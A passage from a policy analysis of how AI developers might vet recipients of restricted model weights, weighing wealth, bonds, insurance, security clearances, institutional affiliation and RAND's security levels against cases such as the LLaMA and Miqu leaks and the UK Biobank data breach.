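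The argument is weaker if leaks are hard to trace. If the company had only a 5% chance of having to pay for a leak, the measure would save it an expected $1 million a year, and it wouldn't buy the measure either. A developer might therefore improve security more by marking each copy, as Google does with AlphaFold 3, than by choosing richer recipients.

Wealth also gives too little incentive to prevent harm when the harm exceeds what anyone could pay. Even the company worth $500 million would spend at most $20 million a year on the measure, which would prevent $40 million of expected harm. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, every private recipient would be judgment-proof, because none could pay for the damage.

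A recipient that leaks the weights can lose access to future models as well as money. A university laboratory whose research depends on getting the next model may therefore have a stronger reason to be careful than a conglomerate for which the model is one project among hundreds. The developer can withhold future models whatever the recipient's wealth, provided that it finds out about the leak.

Rich applicants can also be hostile. A rival developer might break the contract deliberately, because paying $50 million in damages could cost less than training a similar model. A foreign government has more money than almost any company and may be very hard to sue. Either could apply through a new company with few assets of its own, so a developer that relies on an owner's wealth should require the owner to guarantee the applicant's debts.

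### Damages, bonds and insurance

Choosing recipients for their ability to pay damages makes sense only if victims can claim those damages. After a cyberattack, the victims would have to find out which model the attacker used and whose copy it came from. They would probably also have to show that the recipient was at fault. If a thief kept the stolen weights private, the victims might never trace the attack to a recipient. OpenAI's agreements with its GPT-2 partners did not cap the partners' liability, but nobody could have collected more than a partner owned.

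A bond would give the recipient an incentive to protect the weights, and the developer wouldn't need to judge the recipient's overall wealth. The recipient would deposit a sum that it would lose if its copy leaked. The developer would still need to show whose copy had leaked, but it wouldn't have to win a lawsuit and then search for assets. In the example above, the bond would have to be more than $50 million to make the $2 million measure worth buying if every leak is traced, or more than $100 million if half are.

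Few university laboratories could deposit that much, so a large cash bond would also be a wealth test. A bank, foundation or specialist guarantor could promise the money instead. The guarantor would have to pay if the weights leaked, so it would have a reason to inspect the laboratory's security before agreeing and to keep checking afterwards.

Bonds also give recipients a reason to hide leaks. A laboratory that noticed a missing copy might not tell the developer, in order to save its deposit. The developer could reduce this risk by returning part of the deposit to recipients who report a loss quickly, for example within the 24 hours that OpenAI's biology programme allows for reporting unauthorised access.

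If a recipient with little money leaked the weights, compulsory insurance would help compensate the victims, up to the policy's limit. But it would weaken the recipient's incentive to be careful, because the insurer would bear most of the cost. Insurers can restore some of that incentive by charging careless customers more, making customers pay part of any loss, or refusing to cover those without certain security controls.

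Insurers would struggle to set a fair price. They usually estimate risk from past claims, but no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. They might also refuse to cover attacks by foreign states, which are among the most serious threats to frontier weights. Insurers have data on which security controls are associated with fewer ordinary cyber claims, so they might be better at inspecting recipients than at pricing their risk. A developer could pay for such an inspection without requiring recipients to buy insurance.

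## Do credentials and background checks predict secure handling?

A developer could ignore money and judge applicants by their credentials instead. That word covers at least four things.

| Credential | What a reviewer learns from it | Part of trustworthiness it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | The applicant is a real, named person or organisation | Something to lose, since the developer knows whom to sue | Intent and competence |
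| Degrees and publications | Skill in a research field | Something to lose, in the form of a reputation | Whether the applicant can guard a file |
| Professional security certification | Knowledge of security, and sometimes experience | Competence | Whether the employer follows the certified person's advice |
| Government clearance | Investigators found no serious warning signs in the person's past | Good intent | The security of the computers the person uses |

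A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can train and study models. This helps a developer judge whether an applicant would do good research with the weights, but not whether the applicant would keep them secure. The same skills would also make it easier to remove the model's safeguards.

A security certification is more relevant. The CISSP, a widely held certificate for security professionals, requires an exam and several years of security work. But it is awarded to individuals, and a laboratory could employ a holder while keeping the weights on a server that this person doesn't manage. None of the four credentials shows that an organisation could resist a capable outside attacker.

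### How an American security clearance works

A security clearance involves the most thorough background check in common use. In the United States, it makes someone eligible to see classified information. A directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence applies the same criteria to contractors, grantees and consultants as to government employees, but only if they need to see classified information or hold a sensitive position. A researcher can't apply for a clearance just to satisfy an AI company. A developer that required one could choose only from people the government had already sponsored, nearly all of them American citizens.

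Investigators look into the applicant's past, and an official called an adjudicator weighs what they find against 13 guidelines. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* that no single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant. Adjudicators consider the whole person, including how long ago a problem occurred and whether it is likely to recur, but they resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

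Adjudicators look for unpaid debts, unfiled taxes, gambling problems and wealth the applicant can't explain. These may indicate poor judgement or give someone a way to pressure the applicant. Debts from an illness or a lost job are less worrying, especially if the applicant is repaying them. Adjudicators also consider close contacts abroad, though casual ones matter less, as well as foreign property or business interests and signs that a foreign government is trying to influence the applicant. Finally, they look for crime, a pattern of broken rules and lies on the application, though correcting a false answer before being confronted counts in the applicant's favour.

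Two of the guidelines deal directly with secure handling. One covers sharing protected information, storing it on unauthorised systems or ignoring security rules. The other covers misuse of computers, such as downloading protected files to an unapproved device. A developer could apply both by asking applicants' previous employers about security violations, which would be more relevant than asking about debts.

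Investigators used to recheck people with security clearances only every several years. The government has been replacing those reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which automated systems search criminal, financial and other records for as long as someone holds a clearance. This can reveal an arrest or a bankruptcy soon after it happens. It is much less likely to reveal a private change of loyalty, and it can't detect a badly configured server.

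### Cleared people who spied or leaked

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans known to have committed espionage-related offences, including leaks to the press. When they began, 138 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Of the 62 without a clearance, 21 had an accomplice with current access, and 13 relied on memories or material from access that had ended. In total, about 82% of the offenders used somebody's present or past clearance.

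This doesn't mean that clearance makes people more likely to spy, because people who have never had access to secrets have few to sell. To measure how much vetting helps, researchers would have to compare cleared staff with similar people who got the same access without vetting, and no government would run that experiment.

Known failures are also very rare. Of the offenders who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance, or about 1.4 a year. Assuming for illustration that roughly 3 million people were cleared at any one time, the yearly rate would be about one in 2 million. The rate among foreign-born people in the United States seems similarly low. The Cato Institute (2021) estimated the yearly chance that a given foreign-born person committed an espionage-related crime and was found out at about one in 2.2 million. A developer that rejected everyone born abroad would turn away a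 great many honest people for each spy it avoided. Both rates leave out undetected spies, though, and spying is probably much more common among people with access to something a foreign government badly wants.

Rare offenders are hard to pick out even with a good test, as the lie detector example showed. They also leave researchers little to learn from. Herbig used only simple comparisons because 209 cases were too few for more sophisticated statistics, and the cases changed over time:

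| Characteristic | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 when they began | 56% | 16% |
| Aged 40 or over when they began | 24% | 51% |
| In the uniformed military | 47% | 24% |
| Motivated at least partly by money | 45% | 28% |
| Postgraduate education, where known | 22% | 35% |

A profile based on the 1980s cases would have described young servicemen with money troubles, which would not have fit most later offenders. The rise in offenders' education partly reflects a rise in the wider population, and Herbig lacked education data for 27 of the 67 recent offenders. Still, these cases show no sign that advanced degrees protect against betrayal.

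A capable intelligence service can also choose people who will pass background checks. Ana Montes practiced for lie detector tests when Cuban agents trained her in 1985. She became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and spied for 17 years. Cuban intelligence also recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with classified access. He rose to a top secret clearance at the State Department while he and his wife spied for three decades. They took no payment, so a check of their finances would have found no income from Cuba.

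Other people change after they have been approved. Jim Nicholson, a career CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994 and blamed an expensive divorce. He did not pass a routine lie detector test in October 1995, investigators looked into his travel and finances, and he was arrested 13 months after the test. His case supports repeated checks, although he had already given the Russians the names of CIA trainees. Such checks can also fail. Benjamin Bishop, a military contractor with a top secret clearance, had to report his foreign contacts, so he changed his Chinese girlfriend's name on the forms to a man's name.

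An earlier edition of the same research, from 2002, favoured attention to people who already had clearances over an intensive focus on new applicants, according to the History News Network. The same approach would be sensible for weights. If a laboratory holds a copy for five years, its original staff list will soon be out of date, and a private developer can't search government records to see who has since got into trouble.

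The clearance guidelines weren't written to identify people who leak on principle. Herbig's cases include Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who held clearances and released secrets because they thought the public should know them. An engineer with no debts, no foreign ties and complete loyalty to the United States might likewise leak weights because they believe powerful models should belong to everyone.

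### Vetting people and inspecting laboratories

The US Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the federal health and agriculture departments, checks both laboratories and individuals. Any laboratory that wants to keep a listed germ or toxin, such as anthrax or Ebola virus, must register with the program. At the end of 2024, it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved individuals.

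Each individual goes through a security risk assessment, which consists of an electronic records check by the FBI for a short list of legal bars. An approval lasts three years. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and the FBI identified 18 people as restricted. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious criminal conviction, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one was barred on mental health grounds. Four appealed, all unsuccessfully.

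These criteria are much narrower than those for a clearance. They are quick to apply and leave little room for favouritism, but a careless, bitter or deeply indebted person can still meet them.

The programme also relies on inspections. Inspectors visit a new laboratory before it may hold anything on the list, and check its rooms, records and plans against its application. Laboratories normally have to renew their registration at least every three years, and inspectors can arrive unannounced. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. A laboratory with serious failings can agree to a supervised plan to correct them, or lose its registration, though none did that year.

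Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. In one case the missing material was later recovered, and the other eight were record-keeping errors, such as someone using up a vial without updating the inventory. This is encouraging, but a year without a reported theft at 230 organisations is still compatible with a yearly theft risk as high as about 1.3% per organisation, by the same 95% standard as before. The reports also cover only thefts that a laboratory noticed, and a copied file would be harder to notice than a missing vial.

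### What the anthrax letters show about expert standing

In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone.

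Bruce Ivins had strong credentials, including a doctorate in microbiology, more than 50 publications on anthrax and over two decades of experience producing its spores. He was the sole custodian of the flask that the FBI identified as the source of the anthrax used in the 2001 letter attacks. If the FBI was right, the expertise that qualified him for access also helped him misuse it.

No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI found four mutations in the letter spores and looked for them in 1,070 samples from the laboratories known to hold the same strain. Only eight samples had all four, and all eight traced back to Ivins's flask. In 2011 the National Research Council found this consistent with the flask being the source, but said the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The rest of the case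 was circumstantial and included Ivins's unusual night hours in the laboratory before each mailing.

If the FBI was right about the flask but wrong about Ivins, the culprit was still someone with access to the flask or a sample from it, and the letters would still be an example of how access through a trusted laboratory can go wrong. If the FBI was also wrong about the flask, the case is poor evidence about expert standing.

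A more thorough background check might have kept Ivins out. At a judge's request, a panel of mostly psychiatrists later reviewed his records and concluded that his "decades-long history of mental problems" should have barred him from a clearance and from work with dangerous pathogens, Lawfare reported. The information was in his medical record for anyone who pursued it, according to Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable*.

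Accounts differ on when he was cleared. The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that he needed a "secret" clearance to start work in 1980, two years after he first sought psychiatric treatment. An Army spokeswoman quoted by CBS News said the Army granted him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. He kept his access to the anthrax strain until November 2007. The select agent programme had been running since 2003, so he presumably passed its records check as well.

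The panel had the advantage of hindsight. The Hospitalist warned that experts who assist investigators may be unintentionally biased, and noted that most of the panel's behavioural analysts weren't board-certified in forensic psychiatry. The panel didn't offer a way to identify future attackers. None of its members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). A rule against anyone with a psychiatric history would exclude many safe people and discourage others from getting help. The clearance guidelines avoid this by counting successful treatment in an applicant's favour.

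The FBI had earlier made the opposite mistake with Steven Hatfill, whose expertise made him look guilty. He had worked at the same laboratory, seemed to know how to spread anthrax by post and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. The FBI's interest in him became widely known in 2002. Investigators ruled him out only after they traced the spores to the flask, because he had never had access to the rooms where Ivins kept it.

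Better stock control might also have helped. Investigators found that Ivins hadn't recorded 14 withdrawals from the flask, and that about 220 millilitres were unaccounted for in his log before the letters were sent. He controlled both the material and the record of its use. An administrator who can copy the weights and edit the access log would be in the same position. A laboratory can prevent this by putting someone else in charge of the log, whatever degrees the administrator has.

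### Does security training change what people do?

People can mishandle weights through carelessness as well as malice, and most organisations try to reduce carelessness with training. Phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, are a good test of this training because researchers can send fake ones and count how many people click.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each month, employees received one of ten fake phishing emails. Employees who clicked saw an error page if they were in the control group, or a training page if they were in one of the four other groups. The training was either general or about the specific email, and either static or interactive.

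Trained employees clicked on phishing emails less often, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of the control group fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about holiday policy. Employees who had recently finished the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long ago.

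One reason is that people ignored the training. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions on the training pages, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

Earlier research on training is mixed. Ho and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which training worked well, but the volunteers in those studies had set aside time for it. In workplaces, Lain and colleagues' 15-month trial of 14,000 employees found that trained staff did worse than untrained staff, and a trial by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference. A survey of 7,089 Korean organisations linked more time spent on training to fewer incidents, but organisations that take training seriously probably take other precautions too.

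An improvement of 1.7 percentage points does little for a laboratory, because an attacker may need only one person to click. Suppose 50 employees each independently have a 10% chance of falling for an email, the typical rate in the trial. The chance that at least one of them clicks is 99.5%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7%. A certificate that all staff have completed a security course is therefore very weak evidence that they would keep the weights safe. For its higher cybersecurity tiers, Anthropic requires a login method that doesn't work on fake sites, which protects even the staff who click.

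These trials tested short courses for ordinary employees, so they don't show that professional certifications are useless. A certified specialist might be the person who installs the better login system. But there seems to be no comparable trial of whether hiring certified staff prevents breaches, and careful organisations are probably more likely to hire them.

### The best case for credentials

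Credentials are more useful for establishing who an applicant is than for predicting how well they will protect model weights. Ten years of publications, and former colleagues who will confirm them over the phone, are much harder to invent than a name and an email address, which anyone can make up in a few minutes. An attacker could still take over a real scientist's email account, so a reviewer should contact the applicant through a number or address found independently.

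Identity checks also make people traceable. If each copy of the weights carries a hidden mark, as with AlphaFold 3, investigators can start with the verified recipient of a leaked copy. Professionals have more to lose than anonymous users, since a leak could end a career. But the deterrent is probably weaker than for classified information. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy technician, got 30 years in prison for trying to pass submarine secrets to people he thought were Russian agents. A researcher who leaked a company's weights might face only a lawsuit.

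Expertise is a sensible requirement when the work depends on it. Someone who wants the weights to study a model's internals should be able to show they know how, and a team that tests a model for help with biological weapons needs biologists. The team may also need people with clearances if the work involves classified threat information. Besides a degree, a developer could accept published code or a successful project on a model with public weights as proof of skill, which would be fairer to people who taught themselves.

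Since all of these checks are cheap, a developer could run them first and send inspectors only to the applicants who pass.

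## Does institutional affiliation predict secure handling?

Many schemes for sharing restricted models or data require applicants to belong to a recognised institution. Meta required this for its first LLaMA model, and affiliation is also a condition of AlphaFold 3's academic-use rule and of access to UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. Unlike a degree or a clearance, affiliation brings an organisation into the agreement as well as a person.

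### What the institution is supposed to add

A developer can hold an institution to a contract. A university will still be there after the researcher has moved to another job, and it has assets and lawyers who will respond to the developer. It probably also has a security department that can update machines, monitor the network and close old accounts. Colleagues may notice if someone copies files they don't need. The institution has a reason to make its staff follow the rules, because a breach could damage its reputation and their chances of getting the next model.

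Institutional affiliation makes secure handling more likely only if the institution helps protect the weights. A university's lawyers may sign an agreement that the doctoral student running the model has never read. The security department may protect the payroll system while each research group manages its own server. Some American universities have paid penalties over alleged breaches of security rules in government contracts. Colleagues can't see someone copy the weights from a cloud account that only that person uses. A temporary worker who will leave in three months also cares much less about the institution's reputation than its president does.

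The basic weakness of affiliation as a proxy is that the institution signs the agreement while students, employees and contractors hold the files. A developer that checks only whether the institution is real and respectable learns very little about those people or their computers.

### Three models that reached people nobody had approved

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to people who applied. People at academic, government and civil society organisations and at industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world were eligible. Meta decided on applications case by case, CyberScoop reported.

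On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted LLaMA's weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. They shared the weights as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta couldn't stop the spread by getting one website to delete the file. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, this was the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public.

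Meta replied that it shared such models so researchers could help evaluate them. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers Meta had approved to receive LLaMA's weights, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted sandbox instead. The senators accepted that outsiders can find more flaws in a model when they have all of it, but they thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread. A press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), repeated their view that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg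 declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Meta doesn't appear to have publicly identified the person who uploaded the LLaMA weights. The uploader could have been an approved researcher, someone who copied a researcher's files, or an applicant who lied about having an affiliation. Only the first two would show that genuine affiliation failed to protect the weights. The case is better evidence against approving many people quickly, since even a tiny risk per person adds up.

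The next leak is easier to trace to an institution. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tried it suspected it came from the French developer Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. According to Mensch, it was an old model that Mistral had built by further training Meta's Llama 2 so the company could start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored less precisely to save space.

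Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark identifying a file's source. This may have helped Mistral identify the customer, though he didn't explain how it did so. The watermark didn't deter the employee, who may not have known about it, and it couldn't undo the leak. Other people were soon making modified versions of the model. Mensch didn't publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and joked in a comment there that the poster might consider crediting Mistral.

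Mistral could have sued the customer or cut it off, but one of the customer's employees, an enthusiastic one, still leaked the model. However, Mensch described the model as one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", so the customer may not have had to guard it very carefully. A company that received a frontier model under strict conditions might have protected it better.

The third case involved hosted access. A few members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's account on 21 April. They reportedly used the model regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's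 environment. The Next Web reported that an employee of an Anthropic contractor appeared to have been involved and that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems.

Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's launch partners carefully, but the reported access came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A developer can therefore choose its approved institutions well and still have a problem with a company that isn't among them. The same could happen to any approved institution that lets its contractors use the weights. Because this was hosted access, Anthropic could at least shut the users out without tracking down copies of the weights.

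### What happened at UK Biobank

UK Biobank has much more experience of relying on institutions than any AI developer has. It has let outside researchers use its data since 2012 and has approved more than 20,000 scientists. The data include test results, questionnaire answers and health records, with names and other direct identifiers removed. Until 2024, researchers could download most of the data to their own computers, much as a recipient would download weights.

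The charity's oversight committee set out the access rules in a June report (UK Biobank, 2026). The table shows who was responsible for making sure each rule was followed.

| Requirement | Who checked it |
|---|---|
| The institution has a record of genuine health research and isn't in a country under British, American or EU sanctions | UK Biobank, before approval |
| Each researcher belongs to a recognised research organisation and isn't on a sanctions list | UK Biobank, before approval |
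| The project is health research in the public interest | UK Biobank, before approval |
| Only people registered on the project use the data | The institution, which confirmed it in a yearly report |
| Researchers keep the data secure and don't pass them on | The institution, under a contract |
| Researchers delete the data when the project ends, usually after three years | The project's lead researcher, who had to confirm it, though the contract allowed UK Biobank to audit |

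UK Biobank thus checked who people were and what they wanted to study, but mostly left secure handling to the institutions.

Some researchers then accidentally published participants' data when posting the code behind their results, as journals often require. UK Biobank first noticed this in 2022. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote in March 2026 that only a "small proportion" of scientists had done it. UK Biobank had introduced compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication, and daily automated searches for exposed data.

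In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, the privacy researcher Luc Rocher, posting as Cynddl, counted 110 legal takedown notices that UK Biobank had sent to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The notices covered 197 collections of code by 170 developers. These numbers can't be turned into an error rate for approved researchers, because UK Biobank seems to have sent legal notices mainly when it couldn't identify who had posted the data, and many of those people had probably never been approved. If so, the data had already spread beyond the people who signed for them, which is worrying in a different way.

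A more serious breach came to light on 14 April 2026, when an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank looked at more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer data about individual participants, including one that advertised records on all 500,000.

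By then, UK Biobank had moved most research to an online platform. The platform blocked downloads of the original data but let researchers take away their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records. In two of the three cases, the lead researchers told UK Biobank that someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. One was a postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital, and the other was a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital. The third listing included a screenshot of data from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but a dataset obtained from the seller matched a project at another hospital. In June the UK Biobank committee still had no clear explanation for the mismatch.

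These hospitals were real research institutions with approved projects and signed contracts that prohibited everything that happened. But a contract with a hospital doesn't stop a researcher from giving a colleague a password, and an institution that doesn't know about it will honestly report that only registered people have access.

Affiliation was more useful after the breach, because an anonymous recipient would have been much harder to find or punish. UK Biobank matched the data to particular projects, in one case from a screenshot alone, and knew whom to contact. The lead researchers at two of the hospitals found out who was responsible, and Tongji Hospital reported that it had inspected that person's storage devices. UK Biobank banned the institutions it considered responsible. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

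Even so, the committee warned that its account relied heavily on what the institutions had said, which it had little opportunity to verify independently. An institution that may be at fault has a reason to blame a junior employee and report that every copy is gone. An expert who advised the committee also pointed out that UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed all the listings, so it might never have known about them without the tip.

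The older downloads are perhaps the best warning for a developer that wants to lend out weights. According to the report, UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they deleted it after their contracts ended. Many may have deleted the data and ignored the paperwork, but UK Biobank couldn't tell which ones had. A developer would be in the same position if hundreds of laboratories promised to delete a model and then stopped responding.

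UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April because of misconduct by a few researchers, so thousands who had done nothing wrong lost access. It hoped to start reopening in September but missed that date. In October Collins announced that an independent security company had found that the platform met its security requirements. In mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control NHS data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, planned for 16 December, is due to include an update on a staged reopening.

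UK Biobank's new rules rely less on trust in institutions. Staff will check files before researchers can take them off the platform, and users will need two-factor login, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. Collins's *UKB-RAP* (2026) limited access to people and institutions that have completed their training, yearly reports and deletions. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank will also examine applicants' ability to manage data, as well as their identity and qualifications. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the end of downloads because it fixed a weakness "built on trust".

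UK Biobank relied on trust for so long because the software for a secure shared platform wasn't available in 2012 and because checking is expensive. The charity estimated that manually reviewing everything researchers wanted to take off the platform would require more than 80 full-time staff.

### Are these cases typical?

Institutional affiliation probably does not predict secure handling. Leaks get reported because they are news. A laboratory that keeps a model's weights secure for three years and then deletes them rarely makes the news, and it may not even be allowed to reveal that it had them. Suppose developers made 50 restricted releases and two leaked. If journalists covered both leaks and only one of the 48 successes, a reader would see two leaks in three releases, although the real rate was 4%.

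Some institutional recipients appear to have handled access securely. OpenAI's four GPT-2 partners apparently kept the model private until its public release, and most of UK Biobank's scientists don't seem to have exposed any data. Nobody has reported a leak of the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, but that laboratory is used to guarding nuclear secrets, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary university would handle model weights.

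There is also a bias in the other direction, because some cases that look like secure handling may be thefts that nobody has noticed. UK Biobank relied on an anonymous tip to learn of a theft, even though the thief was advertising the data, which shows how easily a theft can go unnoticed.

A bigger problem, as with spies who held security clearances, is that there is no comparison group. The schemes required an affiliation, so nearly everyone who could leak the weights had one. Affiliated people may well be more careful on average, but these cases show only that affiliation isn't enough to prevent leaks.

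Affiliated institutions also differ from one another in how they handle data. All of the institutions that had downloaded UK Biobank's data had passed the same entry test, yet some confirmed that they had deleted it and hundreds gave no such confirmation. Affiliation can't explain that difference, because they all had it. For the same reason, it can't help a developer choose among universities that apply for model weights.

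Some of UK Biobank's failures wouldn't carry over to weights. A small table of patients can slip into a folder of code unnoticed, but a frontier model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so a researcher is unlikely to publish one by mistake. Other failures would carry over easily, because people lend passwords and temporary staff leave whatever the file contains. The number of users also matters more for weights. If 99% of 20,000 scientists are careful, 200 are not, and a single public leak may end a weights scheme, while UK Biobank can have a small exposure of data taken down and continue operating.

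### Who gets shut out

Requiring an affiliation excludes people without one, however secure their computers are. An independent researcher can't apply to UK Biobank, for example. A new institute would also struggle to qualify, because it has to show a record of health research, which is hard to build without data.

The value of requiring an institutional affiliation depends on how many careless applicants the rule excludes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants would keep the weights secure, and that 95% of these careful applicants and 90% of the careless ones belong to a recognised institution. The rule would admit 855 careful applicants and 90 careless ones, so the careless share would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%. The developer would have rejected 45 careful applicants to exclude 10 careless ones. The rule can't do much good if most applicants of both kinds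 have an affiliation.

Independent researchers have no colleague to review the access log, so there is a reasonable case for some extra condition. But the developer could ask for that review directly. For example, a researcher could keep the weights on a university's machines, with the university's staff controlling the log, without joining the faculty. An honorary post that comes with only a title and an email address would satisfy an affiliation rule without making the weights any more secure. Some universities also let former students keep their email addresses, so an address isn't good evidence that someone still belongs there.

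Small companies can sign contracts, and a company with five employees may know exactly who has a copy of the weights. Its main disadvantages are fewer people to share duties and less to lose in a lawsuit. A reviewer may also reject the company because they have never heard of it, which is unrelated to either disadvantage.

Unfamiliarity is a particular problem for institutions outside rich countries. A reviewer in California will recognise Oxford but may not know a good university in Kenya or Indonesia, and might need weeks to confirm details that someone nearby could check with a phone call. Developers don't have to exclude these institutions. Researchers in 60 countries have used UK Biobank's data, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a BMJ editorial. But a developer that wanted to save time could easily limit access to famous institutions.

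The three Xianyu listings were all traced to Chinese hospitals, but they are weak evidence that Chinese hospitals are more careless than others. UK Biobank found them by searching a Chinese marketplace, where it would naturally find sellers in China, and the developers who exposed data on GitHub were spread around the world. The editorial notes that intelligence officials had already expressed concern in 2025, after one in five successful applications came from China. An AI developer may still refuse to send frontier weights to China because of the risk of compelled access, but that risk would exist even if a hospital's security were perfect.

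## What would a test of security practice ask?

UK Biobank checked who its applicants were and left secure handling to their institutions. A developer could instead examine how each applicant would protect the weights. It would have to decide which attackers the applicant must be able to stop before writing the questions.

### Five attackers and five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) matches defences to attackers. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class, and placed each defence at the lowest level where attackers could realistically use the method it blocks.

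| Level | Attacker it should stop | What the attacker can spend on one operation | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Access only for relevant staff, an access log, two-factor login, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware login keys; logs that nobody can edit; tests by outside hackers; responders on call day and night |
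| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, approval by several people for each new copy, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state powers such as tapping communications | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100, four independent layers |
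| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network or specialised sealed hardware, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. A layer is independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. Suppose each layer had a 10% chance of failing against some attacker, whatever happened to the others. Two layers would then both fail 1% of the time, and four would all fail 0.01% of the time. But real layers often share staff and suppliers, so an attacker who gets past one may find the next one easier.

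SL3 is a sensible minimum for weights that would do serious harm if they leaked. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An employee of an approved customer leaked Mistral's model, and the same leak could have happened even if the customer had fully met SL2.

The most demanding part of SL3 is that even authorised users shouldn't be able to read the weights file directly, because anyone who can read it can copy it. An organisation can arrange this in several ways:

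- It can offer only functions that its security team has reviewed, such as sending the model text and receiving an answer.
- It can let researchers run any code they like beside the weights but restrict how much data leaves the machine.
- It can let them work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

The restriction on outgoing data works because frontier models are large. RAND gives the example of a server that releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 200 gigabytes with each weight compressed to four bits, so copying it through that server would take almost 60 years. RAND also suggests a looser version in which up to 50 approved researchers each get a gigabyte a month. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take the compressed Llama model in about four months.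 RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind, and recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. A developer should therefore set a separate limit for each model.

This control conflicts with one of the main reasons for wanting a copy, which is to study the model's internals. RAND acknowledges that popular software for this work gives the user full access to the weights, so it doesn't fit any of these arrangements. The isolated room would suit researchers who do this work best, but it costs more and is harder to provide for many people.

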